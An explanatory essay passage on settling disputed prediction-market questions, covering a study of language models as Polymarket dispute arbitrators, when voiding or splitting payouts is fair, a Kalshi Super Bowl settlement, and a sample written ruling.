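A language model holds no voting tokens and can read a long case file quickly, so it might be a good alternative to a vote. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested five models on 259 settled Polymarket events that traders had disputed. Each model could search the web and ruled on every event three times, with the majority answer taken as its ruling. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the final outcome in 232 cases (89.6 per cent), Qwen Max in 231 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 228. The weakest model, a search version of GPT-4o, matched it in 185.

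The models were much worse at predicting disputes. Wen and colleagues gave four of them the rules of 1,098 events, half of which traders later disputed. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o only 40 per cent, which is worse than chance. The researchers infer that disputes arise mainly from unclear or changing events rather than unclear rules. That inference may be too strong, because the models could have missed ambiguities in the rules.

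Agreement with UMA would measure a model's accuracy only if UMA were always right. Suppose UMA is right in 90 per cent of disputes and a model agrees with it in 90 per cent. The model is right in every dispute if it disagrees exactly where UMA is wrong, but in only 80 per cent if it disagrees only where UMA is right.

Two features of the study may also have made agreement easier. The researchers told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision, but a web search can still return later pages that report the outcome. They also describe the typical market history as a proposal, a dispute, a second proposal and a resolution. Under Polymarket's current rules, such a market settles without a vote, so the second proposal may have been obviously right in some of the 259 cases.

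AI capability questions would probably be harder for an AI judge, because the decisive evidence is often in a private log instead of on the web. A model may also be a poor judge of questions about itself or a rival. A resolver can still use a model to list the arguments for each reading or look for gaps in a transcript, then check its work before ruling.

### When to void

The Manifold user dreev argues in *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* that voiding a market often isn't neutral, even though everyone gets their stake back. On Manifold, someone who bought 1,000 shares at 0.30 and sold them at 0.60 loses the profit of 300 if the market is voided. Traders who expect this have less reason to do research. Voiding can also help people cheat. A creator could bet heavily on YES, collect if YES wins, and otherwise claim that the question was ambiguous and void the market to recover the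 stake. Another user, JoshuaWilkes, describes how a trader who notices an ambiguity can do much the same by betting without asking about it, then demanding a void if the ruling goes the other way.

Voiding a question about a closed model can inflate the price of YES, because success is easier to prove than failure. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of being able to solve a puzzle. If it can, somebody proves it 90 per cent of the time. If it can't, somebody tests it thoroughly enough to justify a NO only 20 per cent of the time. The resolver voids the question in all other cases. The chance of YES is then 36 per cent, the chance of NO is 12 per cent, and the chance of a void is 52 per cent. Since a void returns the stakes, the fair price of a YES share is 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 0.75, nearly twice the true probability. If the resolver ruled NO whenever nobody had proved success, the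 fair price would be 0.36, much closer to the true probability of 0.40.

Metaculus warns against questions whose only realistic outcomes are YES and annulment for a similar reason. By dreev's rule of thumb, voiding may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely to arise whether the true answer was YES or NO. A developer's decision to cancel a release may meet this condition if the reasons were commercial, but not if it cancelled because the model performed badly.

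The best argument for voiding a question is that two careful readers can reasonably understand its criteria differently, so any ruling would penalize one of them for something other than bad forecasting. Metaculus has two resolutions that leave forecasts unscored. It resolves a question as "Ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and as "Annulled" if the facts are clear but the question did not provide for them. Conflicting accounts of a private test would make a question Ambiguous. A question about the API score of GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released, would be Annulled unless its criteria covered a cancellation.

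Some resolvers split the payout instead. dreev recommends this when something partly happened, for example by ruling that an event counts as 75 per cent YES. Splitting can also work when the facts remain uncertain. If the resolver's probabilities are accurate on average, a share that pays 0.56 when the claim is 56 per cent likely has the same expected value as one that pays according to the truth. But two people who agreed on an all-or-nothing bet may not want a split, and its size still depends on the resolver's judgement.

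Kalshi settled a disputed contract on the 2026 Super Bowl at its last market price. The rapper Cardi B had danced in the background of the halftime show without a microphone, and traders disagreed about whether she had performed. Kalshi stopped trading and paid YES holders $0.26 a share and NO holders $0.74, according to the law firm Steptoe. Polymarket paid YES on its own contract. One Kalshi YES trader complained to the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and sought about $3,700. The last price partly reflects guesses about how the platform will rule, and a large trader could move it if people expected it to decide the payout. Steptoe advises platforms to limit their discretion over settlement and to disclose in advance how they will handle ambiguities.

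A resolver should void the question when the criteria provide for it, or when two readings are equally fair and nothing traders were told earlier favours one of them. If the question's meaning is clear and only the proof is missing, the resolver should wait until a fixed date and then apply the burden of proof set by the criteria. If the criteria set none, the resolver should choose the more likely answer.

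### A template for the decision

A written decision lets the losing side check the reasoning and gives later resolvers something to follow. This one settles an invented question, and another resolver can keep the headings and replace the details:

> On 1 February 2027 I rule YES on whether Model X could solve the published bridge puzzle in its developer's app by 31 December 2026. I own no shares in this market. The criteria required the model to be able to give a correct solution at least once in ten attempts by 31 December. They accept evidence published by 31 January and do not require a public demonstration before the December deadline. A user posted a screenshot of a correct solution on 28 December. On 12 January an independent tester ran the puzzle ten times, got four correct solutions and published every transcript. The developer confirmed in writing that the app used the same version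 on both dates. I gave no weight to three news articles, because they all repeat the screenshot. Some NO holders argued that the January test came too late, but the criteria set a separate deadline for evidence. Others wanted to exclude answers for which the model ran code, but the criteria allow any tool in the app. I put the chance that this ruling is wrong at about 10 per cent, mainly because nobody outside the company can verify which version the app used in December. An access log that showed a different version would change my mind. I will consider new evidence until 1 March 2027. After that the ruling is final unless somebody shows that the evidence was fraudulent.
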